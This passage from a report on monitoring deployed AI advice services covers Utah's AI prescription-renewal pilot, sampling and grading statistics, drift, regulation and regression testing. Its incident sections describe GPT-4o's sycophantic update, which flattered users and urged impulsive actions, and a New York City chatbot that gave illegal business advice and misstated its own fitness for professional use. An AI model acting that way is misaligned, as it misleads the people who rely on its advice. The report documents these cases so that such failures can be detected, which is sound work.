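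Outside clinicians could fill much of this gap by deciding a random sample of renewals themselves, using the full medical record and without seeing the AI's decision. If 300 such reviews found no dangerous renewals, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Calling the same patients a month later would reveal some problems missing from the records.

The state's safety record can't replace such a review. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Physicians were still approving every renewal then, so the record reflects the AI and the physicians together. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report only the harms it "becomes aware" of, and a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may not think to tell the company. An outside team that tried to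 misuse the system found potential weaknesses, although the Office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

### The dispute over the pilot

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued mainly that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, they said each renewal requires a fresh assessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

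The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, and that the AI must ask about the issues the board had raised in every phase. It also said the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting.

The state's answer is convincing for phase one, when suspending the pilot would have protected few patients and stopped the collection of evidence. But it doesn't address the board's main worry, which is what happens once physicians no longer approve each renewal. To judge that risk, the board would need to know what result would keep the pilot in phase one, and the state's letter contains no such figure.

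The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, was more precise in its June letter to the board, opposing any move to autonomous renewal without independently validated evidence. This position is compatible with continuing phase one, and it is the strongest of the critics' positions because the published results lack such evidence. Public Citizen's warnings about missed laboratory tests and new side effects support the same position, since a reviewer who reads only the AI's notes is likely to miss these dangers.

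The state has accepted part of the criticism. It has set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare. The State of Utah's slides list outside validation of Doctronic's data and stronger requirements on medical records and continuity of care. The state has also begun an independent evaluation, but if this only confirms that Doctronic reported its figures correctly, the doubts about agreement will remain.

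Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its 12-month term began when the last party signed on 24 October 2025, and the Office can extend it once, for up to 12 more months. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October 2026. As of early December, neither the state nor the company appears to have announced an extension, a move to phase two or any results from the independent evaluation.

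Utah widened the programme in October by approving three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new pilots have outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), which corrects an early weakness of Doctronic's pilot.

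One of them goes further than renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how the company Nolla Health may use AI to write patients' first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Nolla should have to pass each stage on its own results, regardless of Doctronic's, because the AI chooses the drug in a first prescription, whereas in a renewal a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen it.

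## Monitoring the system in use

Once the example advice line moves to sampled review, reviewers no longer read most of its 50,000 conversations a month, and most of the remaining serious errors reach users without anyone at the service noticing. The provider has to estimate how many of these errors occur, detect any increase quickly, and find out which users get the bad advice.

For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST, the US standards institute. They found wide agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but few validated methods for doing it. However, older statistical tools from factories and hospitals cover much of what an advice service needs.

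### What to record

To investigate a bad answer, the team has to be able to reconstruct how the system produced it. For each conversation, the service should record:

- the user's messages and the answer exactly as it appeared
- the passages that the search retrieved, with their dates
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the checks
- which checks ran, what they flagged and what happened next
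- what the reviewer saw, decided and changed
- the topic, the language and the interface
- the outcome, if the service learns it

If an answer gives a false condition for Guardian's Allowance, the record shows whether the official page was out of date, the search missed the page, or the model misread it. Each fault needs a different repair. The service should also keep the drafts that its checks blocked, because it can't measure false alarms without them.

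These records are often scattered. The model may run on one company's servers, the search on another's and the review tool on a third's. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as a known problem. If all three systems store the same reference number for each conversation, the team can match their records.

The same records contain what people disclosed about their illnesses, debts and immigration status, and European data-protection law gives health data special protection. Deleting names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, since neighbours could recognise a woman in a small town who is raising her grandson after both his parents died. A service can reduce the risk by storing contact details separately, giving auditors access only to the conversations in their sample, and deleting the full text after a fixed period while keeping the grades, topics and version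 numbers.

Each of these limits makes monitoring harder. If the service deletes the text after 90 days, it can't review the conversation when the family discovers a year later that it missed a payment. A reasonable compromise is to keep graded and disputed conversations longer, and to ask some users at the start for permission to contact them about what happened.

### Why complaints miss most errors

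Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, but users can report only the errors they notice. A grandmother who has never heard of Guardian's Allowance has no reason to be dissatisfied with an answer that omits it. Someone who does discover the error may do so months later and blame the benefits office.

Suppose the example line makes 250 serious errors a month. If one in ten affected users realises that the advice was wrong, and one in five of those gives it a thumbs-down, the service receives five thumbs-downs for serious errors. If 1% of the other users also give a thumbs-down, perhaps because a correct answer told them they didn't qualify, they add about 500. Only about one thumbs-down in 100 concerns a serious error. The total number of thumbs-downs could also fall while the advice got worse, if a new version of the model had a friendlier tone.

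Professionals who use a system may notice more of its errors than the public does, but counting their rejections doesn't give the number of errors either, because some Kenyan clinicians dismissed red alerts that were justified.

The number of complaints can't be used to estimate the error rate, but each complaint is still worth reading. Complaints can reveal a kind of failure missing from the hazard table, and a sudden cluster about one topic can point to a fault sooner than a monthly audit would.

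### Random and risk-based samples

To estimate the error rate, experts have to grade conversations chosen at random. In 2,000 conversations, a true rate of 0.5% would produce about 10 serious errors, and a rate of 1% about 20. If the example line sets its alarm at 16 or more errors, it will have about a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 0.5%, and about an 84% chance of detecting a doubling to 1%. So it needs roughly 2,000 random audits for the usual 80% power to detect that rise. At five minutes each, the audits take 167 hours, a little more than one full-time reviewer works in a month.

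A random sample is a poor way to find rare failures. If a particular hazard produces seriously wrong advice in one conversation in 10,000, it affects five people a month, but a sample of 2,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of including at least one of these failures. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of sampled reviews of medical AI, in which reviewers can judge the cases in the sample but may never see the severe failures that matter most.

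Rare topics cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 US conversations would contain about ten on the topic, far too few to judge the quality of voting advice.

A service therefore also needs a risk-based sample, which includes more of the conversations where serious errors are likely. These might be conversations about medicines or legal deadlines, ones where two checks disagreed about an answer, or ones where the user came back with the same question. The example line might divide a month's work as follows.

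| Conversations | Number in the month | Number audited | Serious errors found | Error rate in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 5,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| All others | 45,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

The team found 32 serious errors, about three times as many as 2,000 random audits would be likely to find, and it can use them to repair the system. But 32 in 2,000 is 1.6%, which would mean 800 serious errors a month. That figure is far too high, because half of the audits came from the riskiest tenth of conversations. To get an estimate for the whole service, the team has to weight each rate by its group's share of all conversations:

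(0.1 × 3%) + (0.9 × 0.2%) = 0.48%

This gives 240 errors a month, close to the target of 250. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary conversations, where two errors in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%, or between 10 and 325 errors in the 45,000 conversations.

The team can reweight the results only if it knows each conversation's chance of selection and every conversation could have been selected. If auditors picked whatever looked suspicious, the team can't calculate an overall error rate from their findings. The Australian regulator's review of 100 pension files has this limitation.

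### How far model graders agree

A model grader (a language model that scores another model's answers) can read all 50,000 conversations, but the number of bad answers it finds depends heavily on which model does the grading.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five fairly small models score 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strictest grader, Gemma3-27B, gave an average score of 0.158, and the most lenient, Ministral-14B, gave 0.072. Ministral had written all the answers, which may explain some of its leniency. Correlations between pairs of graders' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly.

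Gemma3 and Ministral had the highest correlation of any pair. They ranked the answers in a broadly similar order, but differed greatly in how bad they rated them. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also cite work by Nasser in which agreement between model graders on absolute scores was 0.042, where zero is the level expected by chance. This suggests that a service may be able to use one unchanged grader to detect that answers are getting worse, but should not treat the share of answers it flags as an error rate.

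There is less evidence that model graders agree with physicians. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger improvement from Penda's alert tool in Kenya than physicians' ratings did. The grader on the NOHARM cases was probably too strict about actions that an answer only implied. A service therefore has to compare its own grader's ratings with those of its own experts.

### Correcting a grader's count

For this, experts grade a random set of conversations without seeing the model's grades. Comparing the two sets of grades gives the grader's sensitivity, the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of good answers it lets pass. The grader's flags consist of the bad answers it catches and the good answers it flags by mistake:

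flagged rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 5.5% of the example line's conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated rate of serious errors is 0.005 ÷ 0.65, or 0.77%. Of the 2,750 flags, about 270 would be serious errors and the rest false alarms.

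The trouble is that the answer changes a great deal with a tiny change in specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated rate of serious errors | Serious errors a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.945 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.950 | 0.77% | 385 |
| 0.955 | 1.5% | 763 |

An error of half a percentage point in the specificity can make the service look perfect or three times worse than its target. To know the specificity that precisely, experts would have to grade about 7,300 good answers, far more than the 2,000 random audits that would have measured the error rate directly. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 0.60 instead of 0.70, the estimated error rate would rise only from 0.77% to 0.91%.

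The correction works much better for common faults. If the grader flagged 40% of answers for leaving out a useful link, the corrected estimate would be 53.8% with a specificity of 0.95 and 54.2% with 0.955. For rare serious errors, the grader is more useful for choosing which answers experts should read. At a true rate of 0.77%, about one in ten flagged answers contains a serious error, compared with one in 130 answers chosen at random.

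### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the grader's scores for every conversation with expert grades for a small random sample. It takes the grader's average score over all conversations, then adds the average difference between the experts' grades and the grader's scores in the sample.

Suppose the grader marks 30% of all 50,000 answers as leaving out something useful. In a random sample of 500 answers, it marks 31% and the experts mark 26%. The grader's figure is 5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole service is 25%. This correction removes the grader's bias even if the grader is poor, as long as the experts' sample is random. The reason to use the grader as well as the experts is to make the estimate more precise. If the fault occurs in 30% of answers and the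 grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the service needs only a little over half as many expert grades as it would without the grader to get an equally precise estimate.

With the same grader and a serious error rate of 0.5%, the basic method would require about ten times as many expert grades as ignoring the grader, because the grader's false alarms far outnumber the real errors and have to be corrected for. A tuned version gives a noisy grader less weight, which avoids this loss but reduces the experts' work by only about 4%. If the grader wrongly flagged just one good answer in 1,000, the tuned version would reduce their work by more than half. A service that wants to use a model to count serious errors should therefore first reduce the model's false alarms.

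### Charts that distinguish change from chance

The number of errors found varies from audit to audit even when the service has not changed. A control chart plots each count against a limit that it should rarely exceed by chance alone.

Suppose the example line spreads its random audits over the month, at 500 a week. At the target rate of 0.5%, they should average 2.5 serious errors a week, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 1.6. Control charts usually set the limit three standard deviations above the average, here 7.2, so a week with eight or more serious errors raises an alarm.

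Because this chart treats each week separately, it can miss a moderate rise that lasts for months. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of excess errors. Each week the team adds the number of errors found and subtracts 4, which lies between the 2.5 errors expected at a rate of 0.5% and the 5 expected at 1%. If the total falls below zero, the team resets it to zero. A total of 5 or more triggers an alarm. In this invented example, the true error rate doubles at the start of week 4.

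| Week | Serious errors in 500 audits | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 (alarm) |

The control chart raises no alarm in these seven weeks because no single week reaches eight errors. On average, the CUSUM chart would detect a doubling in errors after about five weeks, and the control chart after seven or eight. The CUSUM chart would also raise fewer false alarms, about one every 300 weeks compared with one every 235.

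Five weeks is still a long time, because the doubling would cause nearly 300 additional serious errors before the alarm. A larger failure, such as a jump to 5%, would put about 25 serious errors in the first week's audits, and either chart would detect it at once.

Checking more often doesn't solve the problem by itself, because random variation can look like a real change at every check. If a team ran a significance test on each week's results with the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed. Testing 12 groups of users every week would produce about 31 false alarms that year. Staff who investigate that many will probably start to ignore them.

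The team should first decide how many false alarms a year it can investigate, then set the limits to match. It can also draw a fresh sample after an alarm, since a chance cluster is unlikely to appear twice. Hazards with an error budget of zero need no chart, because a single case is enough to start an investigation.

### Drift

Drift is a change in the users, questions, facts or model that makes earlier test results out of date. The error rate can rise even if the system handles every topic as well as before. Suppose the example line gives seriously wrong advice in 3% of conversations about tax returns and 0.35% of all others. For most of the year, tax returns make up 5% of conversations and the overall rate is 0.48%. In January, as the filing deadline approaches, their share rises to 20% and the overall rate reaches 0.88%. Extra reviewers for that month, or temporary referrals to a tax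 charity, might help more than a new model.

The team can detect this sort of change without expert grading. It can track topics, languages, message lengths and the share of answers that each check flags, and compare them every day with the same season last year. These figures reveal a change quickly, but not its cause. If flags rise from 6% of answers to 9%, the advice may be worse, or people may be asking harder questions.

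Facts can change overnight. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that American registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states or even precincts and change with each election cycle. An answer that was correct in the spring can send a voter to the wrong place in November. For such facts, a calendar of known changes works better than an audit, because staff can update the sources on the day and test the affected questions before anyone asks them.

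Drift also affects the graders. A model grader that had a specificity of 0.95 on last year's questions may have a different specificity on this year's, or after its supplier updates it. Experts therefore have to keep grading a small random sample for as long as the service uses the grader.

### Results for each group of users

A good overall rate can hide bad advice to a small group. If 5% of users write in Spanish, 2,000 random audits will include about 100 of their conversations. Finding no serious errors in those 100 would rule out only serious-error rates above 3%, which is six times the example line's target. The service has to audit conversations from such groups at a higher rate and then reweight the results.

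Monitoring should also report how often the system gives no answer. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a test of voting questions for the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In Spanish, 32% of responses were refusals, errors or non-answers, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An accuracy figure that left out unanswered questions would hide this difference. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

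A service can easily record users' language, but disability, income and what people would otherwise have done are harder to record because it has to ask. It can limit the private information it holds by asking only a random sample of users and making the questions optional, though people who decline may differ from those who reply.

### Tests by outsiders before the 2026 midterms

An outside organisation can check a system by asking it questions and checking the answers, even though it can't see the provider's logs. Several groups did this before the US midterm elections of November 2026, and their work is an unusually good example from outside medicine.

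Innovating for the Public Good commissioned one of the largest tests. By late October it covered 151,872 answers from seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and applied them to every candidate in 63 close races. In a sample of October answers about the practicalities of voting, 13.9% stated an inaccurate or outdated fact. The more useful figure is the 5.9% of answers that could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

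Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The rates for voters' real questions could differ, because the test didn't weight its questions by how often people ask them, and people may ask a chatbot different sorts of questions than they type into a search box.

Results can also depend on which version of a product the testers use. Software developers usually reach a model through a separate interface, and its answers there may differ from those on the public website.

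Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested models through developer interfaces in 2024. A Meta spokesman called the results "meaningless" because the public would not use that version of its model. Proof News acknowledged the limitation but replied that many apps are built on those interfaces, so voters may use them without knowing it.

Meta's objection is reasonable in principle, since the model is only one part of an advice system, but the public version isn't always better. When Wu and colleagues typed some of their medical cases into several products by hand, every product they had also tested through a developer interface did worse than it had through that interface, although the two sets of tests took place at slightly different times. Testers could settle such a dispute by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and having graders score the answers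 without knowing which interface produced them.

Providers also run their own tests. Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) put more than 600 election prompts to two of its models, which searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. The company concluded that Claude was consistently directing users to current information. But the test measured only whether the models searched, and a model that searches can still choose an outdated page or misread a current one. A provider that monitors steps such as searching, but not the answers themselves, can easily miss these errors.

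The definition of an error affects the result at least as much as the interface. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed. States United, an American group that works on election rules, also tested ChatGPT and Google's AI. According to CyberScoop, the rate of false statements from both had fallen to zero in the 2026 follow-up, which covered Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website.

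A provider can learn from such tests even if it disputes the overall results. It should ask for the failed questions, test them on the version its users see and add the confirmed errors to its own test set. Publishing the results by topic and language would let outsiders check whether the fixes worked.

### What regulators require

The European Union has the most detailed general rules on monitoring AI after release. The EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience of how those systems are used, so that they can spot anything that needs immediate correction. They must base this monitoring on a written plan in the system's technical documentation.

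Most providers don't yet have to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education or employment
- 2 August 2028 for AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices
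- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities will use

Many advice systems may never come under these duties. A chatbot that only explains tax rules does not obviously fit any of the high-risk uses on Cooley's list, although wrong answers could cost its users a lot of money.

In the United States, the duties depend mainly on whether the system counts as a medical device. If it does, the manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning of them. Like complaints, this reporting works only if somebody notices the harm and connects it with the advice. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices also plan how to monitor performance after release, and in September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure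 that performance and detect drift. Some software that advises clinicians does not count as a device, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, but this exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

NIST has no power to enforce monitoring, and its March 2026 report sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues divide the work into six kinds of monitoring:

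- whether the system still does its job
- whether the service runs without interruption
- how well it works for the people who use it
- whether it resists attack and misuse
- whether it follows the law
- what effect it has on society at large

They leave open who should do each part, how often, and how much people should do instead of machines. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for more guidance. Until they get it, the customer is often in the best position to insist on monitoring. A council that buys a benefits chatbot can use the contract to require random audits, results for each group of users, and access to the logs.

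## Model updates, incidents and withdrawal

Advice often gets worse because the provider or its supplier deliberately changed something, for example by adopting a newer model, rewording an instruction, adding a source or redesigning a screen. Any such change creates a new system, and the earlier test results came from the old one.

An AI service can get worse even if its model doesn't change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its programming tool in spring 2026 to three changes to the tool. The company had reduced the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep most final answers to 100 words or fewer. The word limit passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of tests, run after users complained, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. In an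 advice service, a limit like this could make the model leave out a relevant benefit, such as Guardian's Allowance.

Suppliers can also change a hosted model without announcing it. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) recommends staying on a dated version of the model where possible, because prompts that worked with GPT-4o failed or needed adjusting with GPT-5. A service that can't do this can ask the model the same few questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers.

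### What to retest

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail questions it used to answer correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. Llama 3.1 scored 23.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3 on a set of mathematics problems, but it failed 228 of the 1,139 that Llama 3 had solved. These models are old, and updates to leading models may cause fewer such failures. On mathematics and programming, the old model's confidence poorly predicted which correct answers would become wrong, so it isn't enough to retest only the questions the old model was least confident about.

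Different changes call for different tests.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model | Everything, including how often the checks miss the new model's errors |
| Instructions | All past failures, with particular attention to omissions |
| Sources | Questions that depend on the changed pages, and whether the search finds them |
| Interface | Whether real users still give the necessary facts and understand the answer |
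| Check or model grader | Known errors and known sound answers |

For most of these tests, the team needs a regression set: past failures paired with expert-approved answers. Each failure should appear in several wordings, along with similar cases that need a different answer. If the system once failed to mention Guardian's Allowance, the set should also include a case about a grandmother who doesn't qualify, to check whether the fix made the system recommend the allowance to everyone. The set should stay private, because a future model might be trained on a published set and pass by memorising the answers.

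Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend grouping the tests by risk, running each one several times and blocking an update if any group misses its pass mark. They tried this on only 25 programming prompts, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works. But the method follows the same reasoning as setting a separate budget for serious errors.

A regression set shows only whether old faults have returned. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on fresh questions too, and measuring how often the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or escalating:

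*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

Here *g*(*x*) is a version's outcome for request *x*. Suppose the old and new versions each escalate 60 of 1,000 test conversations and answer the rest, but only 40 of the escalated conversations are the same. Each version then escalates 20 conversations that the other answers, so 40 outcomes have changed and *D* is 4%. Experts should start with the 20 that the new version no longer escalates. *D* doesn't count answers that change from right to wrong, so experts still have to grade the content.

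Model graders need the same care when they are updated. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models identical instructions for grading search results. On one dataset, exact agreement with human grades fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 mini. With another set of instructions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A team should never update the adviser and its grader together, because it couldn't tell which update had changed the scores.

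### A small share of users first

Even a well-tested update should go to a small, randomly chosen share of users first, with stopping rules written in advance. Suppose an update raises the example line's serious error rate from 0.5% to 5%, and the team takes a week to notice. The update would cause about 525 additional serious errors if every user had it, but about 26 if only 5% of users did.

Small changes are much harder to detect in a small release. In that week, 5% of users have about 580 conversations. Experts who read them all would expect to find about three serious errors at the old rate and six at double that rate, and that difference could be due to chance.

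A more sensitive test is to run both versions silently on the same past questions. Suppose their answers to 5,000 questions differ in substance 300 times. Experts grade those 300 pairs without knowing which version wrote which answer, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes a pair. In 22 pairs only the new version is seriously wrong, and in 8 only the old one is. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

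The team also has to keep the old version ready, including its model, instructions, search settings and checks. It should handle the facts separately, because restoring last month's document collection could bring back last year's benefit rates. The supplier may retire the old model. According to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, OpenAI offers organisations older models in ChatGPT only "for a limited transition period". A service that could lose its old model this way needs a second model that has already passed its tests, or enough staff to take over urgent cases.

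### How OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This is dangerous in an adviser, because someone who wants to stop taking a medicine may get encouragement instead of a warning.

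OpenAI's update did well on most of the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for the model discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results. It later said this was "the wrong call".

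OpenAI initially said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One of them trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users also relied partly on these ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a problem they had helped cause.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night they changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, on a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

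The company acted quickly once it recognised the fault. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but staff might not have found the fault any sooner if they had still relied on ratings instead of reading conversations.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. It did not describe any effort to find people who had acted on the model's encouragement, though an advice service would need to do this.

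### What to do when advice has been wrong

Suppose a welfare adviser tells the example line that it has been giving a false condition for Guardian's Allowance. The provider should take these steps in order:

1. **Stop or narrow the service.** Whoever is on duty should be able to switch off the topic at once, without asking permission. They should save the logs and the faulty version before anyone repairs it.
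2. **Find everyone who received the advice.** Searching for the false sentence will miss other wordings and answers that left the allowance out. The team should retrieve every conversation about a child whose parents have died, going back to when the fault began, and have experts read them.
3. **Correct it.** Each person needs to know what was wrong, what the right answer is and what to do now. Staff should start with people who have a deadline approaching and help them repair the damage. A public notice may reach people who left no contact details.
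4. **Establish the cause in the whole system.** "The model made it up" explains only part of the failure. The team also has to learn why the source check and the reviewer passed the answer, and why an outsider noticed first.
5. **Add a test.** The new test should fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one.
6. **Report.** The provider should tell the regulator where the law requires it, the organisation that pays for the service, and any other service that uses the same component.

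The topic should reopen only after the repaired version passes the new test and the rest of the regression set.

### Near misses

A near miss is an error that could have harmed somebody but didn't. Suppose a reviewer is about to approve a dangerous dose and catches the error only because her mother takes the same drug. In the records, the rejected answer looks like a success for human review, and only the reviewer knows that she almost approved it.

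Near misses are more common than harm. If reviewers catch 80% of the serious errors that reach them, they stop four for every one that gets through, so the caught errors give the team more cases to learn from. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests counting near misses alongside safety incidents during a limited release.

Staff will keep such events to themselves if reporting them could get them fired. A service should therefore promise not to punish people for honest mistakes they report, while still acting against anyone who falsifies records. Managers shouldn't set a target for fewer reports, because a rise may only mean that staff trust the promise. There is little direct evidence on this from AI advice services. The argument for it is that some of the most useful information is known only to the person who nearly made the mistake.

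### Air Canada's refund advice

In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

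In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the case doesn't settle whether a clear term could protect a company.

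The system lacked a step to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page before sending it. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it was, but such a check would suit either a scripted system or a language model.

The airline also failed to correct the harm. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the fault so that the company could update it. But an update doesn't help people who have already followed the advice, and Moffatt got no refund until the tribunal ordered payment a year later.

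### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. In March 2024, reporters found that it told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both illegal in the city. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept it online while staff worked on the faults. The city added a warning not to use the answers as professional advice, but when a reporter asked, the chatbot said it was suitable for professional business advice.

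A city official had earlier said of the Air Canada case at a public panel, "That can't happen to government." Telling staff that an error must never happen gives them little encouragement to report one.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions. The agency reported accuracy above 95%, but the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 when they counted every question asked. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71% of ratings were negative, while the agency divided the negative ratings by all questions and got about 2%. Neither figure measures how often the advice was wrong. The agency disputed the audit's findings.

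The city lacked a release test that could have stopped the launch. A lawyer could have checked the chatbot's answers to a few dozen basic questions about tips, wages and cash in a day or two. The agency says it tested the chatbot, but the only record of its 2023 tests that it gave the auditors was a one-page summary. After the reporters' findings, the city also needed a rule for switching off answers about employment and housing until someone had fixed them.

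The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and chose to close it to save money. By 4 February 2026, almost two years after the reporters' first findings, the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to NYC.gov. The closure probably did little harm, because the chatbot received only about 1,100 questions a month and the official pages were still available. For the same reasons, the city could have closed it much earlier.

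### When to freeze, narrow or withdraw a service

A provider should write its rules for a bad month before one happens. The example line might use these:

| What the audits show | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| The service has used half its monthly error budget in a week | Audits more conversations and postpones new features |
| The service has spent its budget | Makes only repairs and factual updates, and returns the worst topics to full human review |
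| Advice on one topic, or to one group, is worse than the alternative | Closes that topic, or refers that group elsewhere |
| An error with a budget of zero has occurred | Stops the topic at once and begins the incident procedure |
| The whole service is worse than the alternatives, and repairs have failed | Withdraws it |

Using up the error budget is not in itself a reason to close the service. If the example line's serious error rate doubled to 1%, it would make 500 serious errors a month, but the same people would encounter 1,850 without it.

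Closing the service could do even more harm than that figure suggests, because people may have fewer alternatives now than at launch. Suppose professionals now have room for only 4,000 of the 10,000 people who would once have seen them, and the other 6,000 would do nothing. Those 10,000 people would encounter 340 serious errors instead of 100, and the total without the service would rise to 2,090. The provider should therefore re-estimate the baseline before withdrawing the service, based on the help people could get now.

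If the provider closed its own advice desk, it should set a date for restoring the desk and then withdraw the system. Until then, the provider can refer as many people as the professionals can take.

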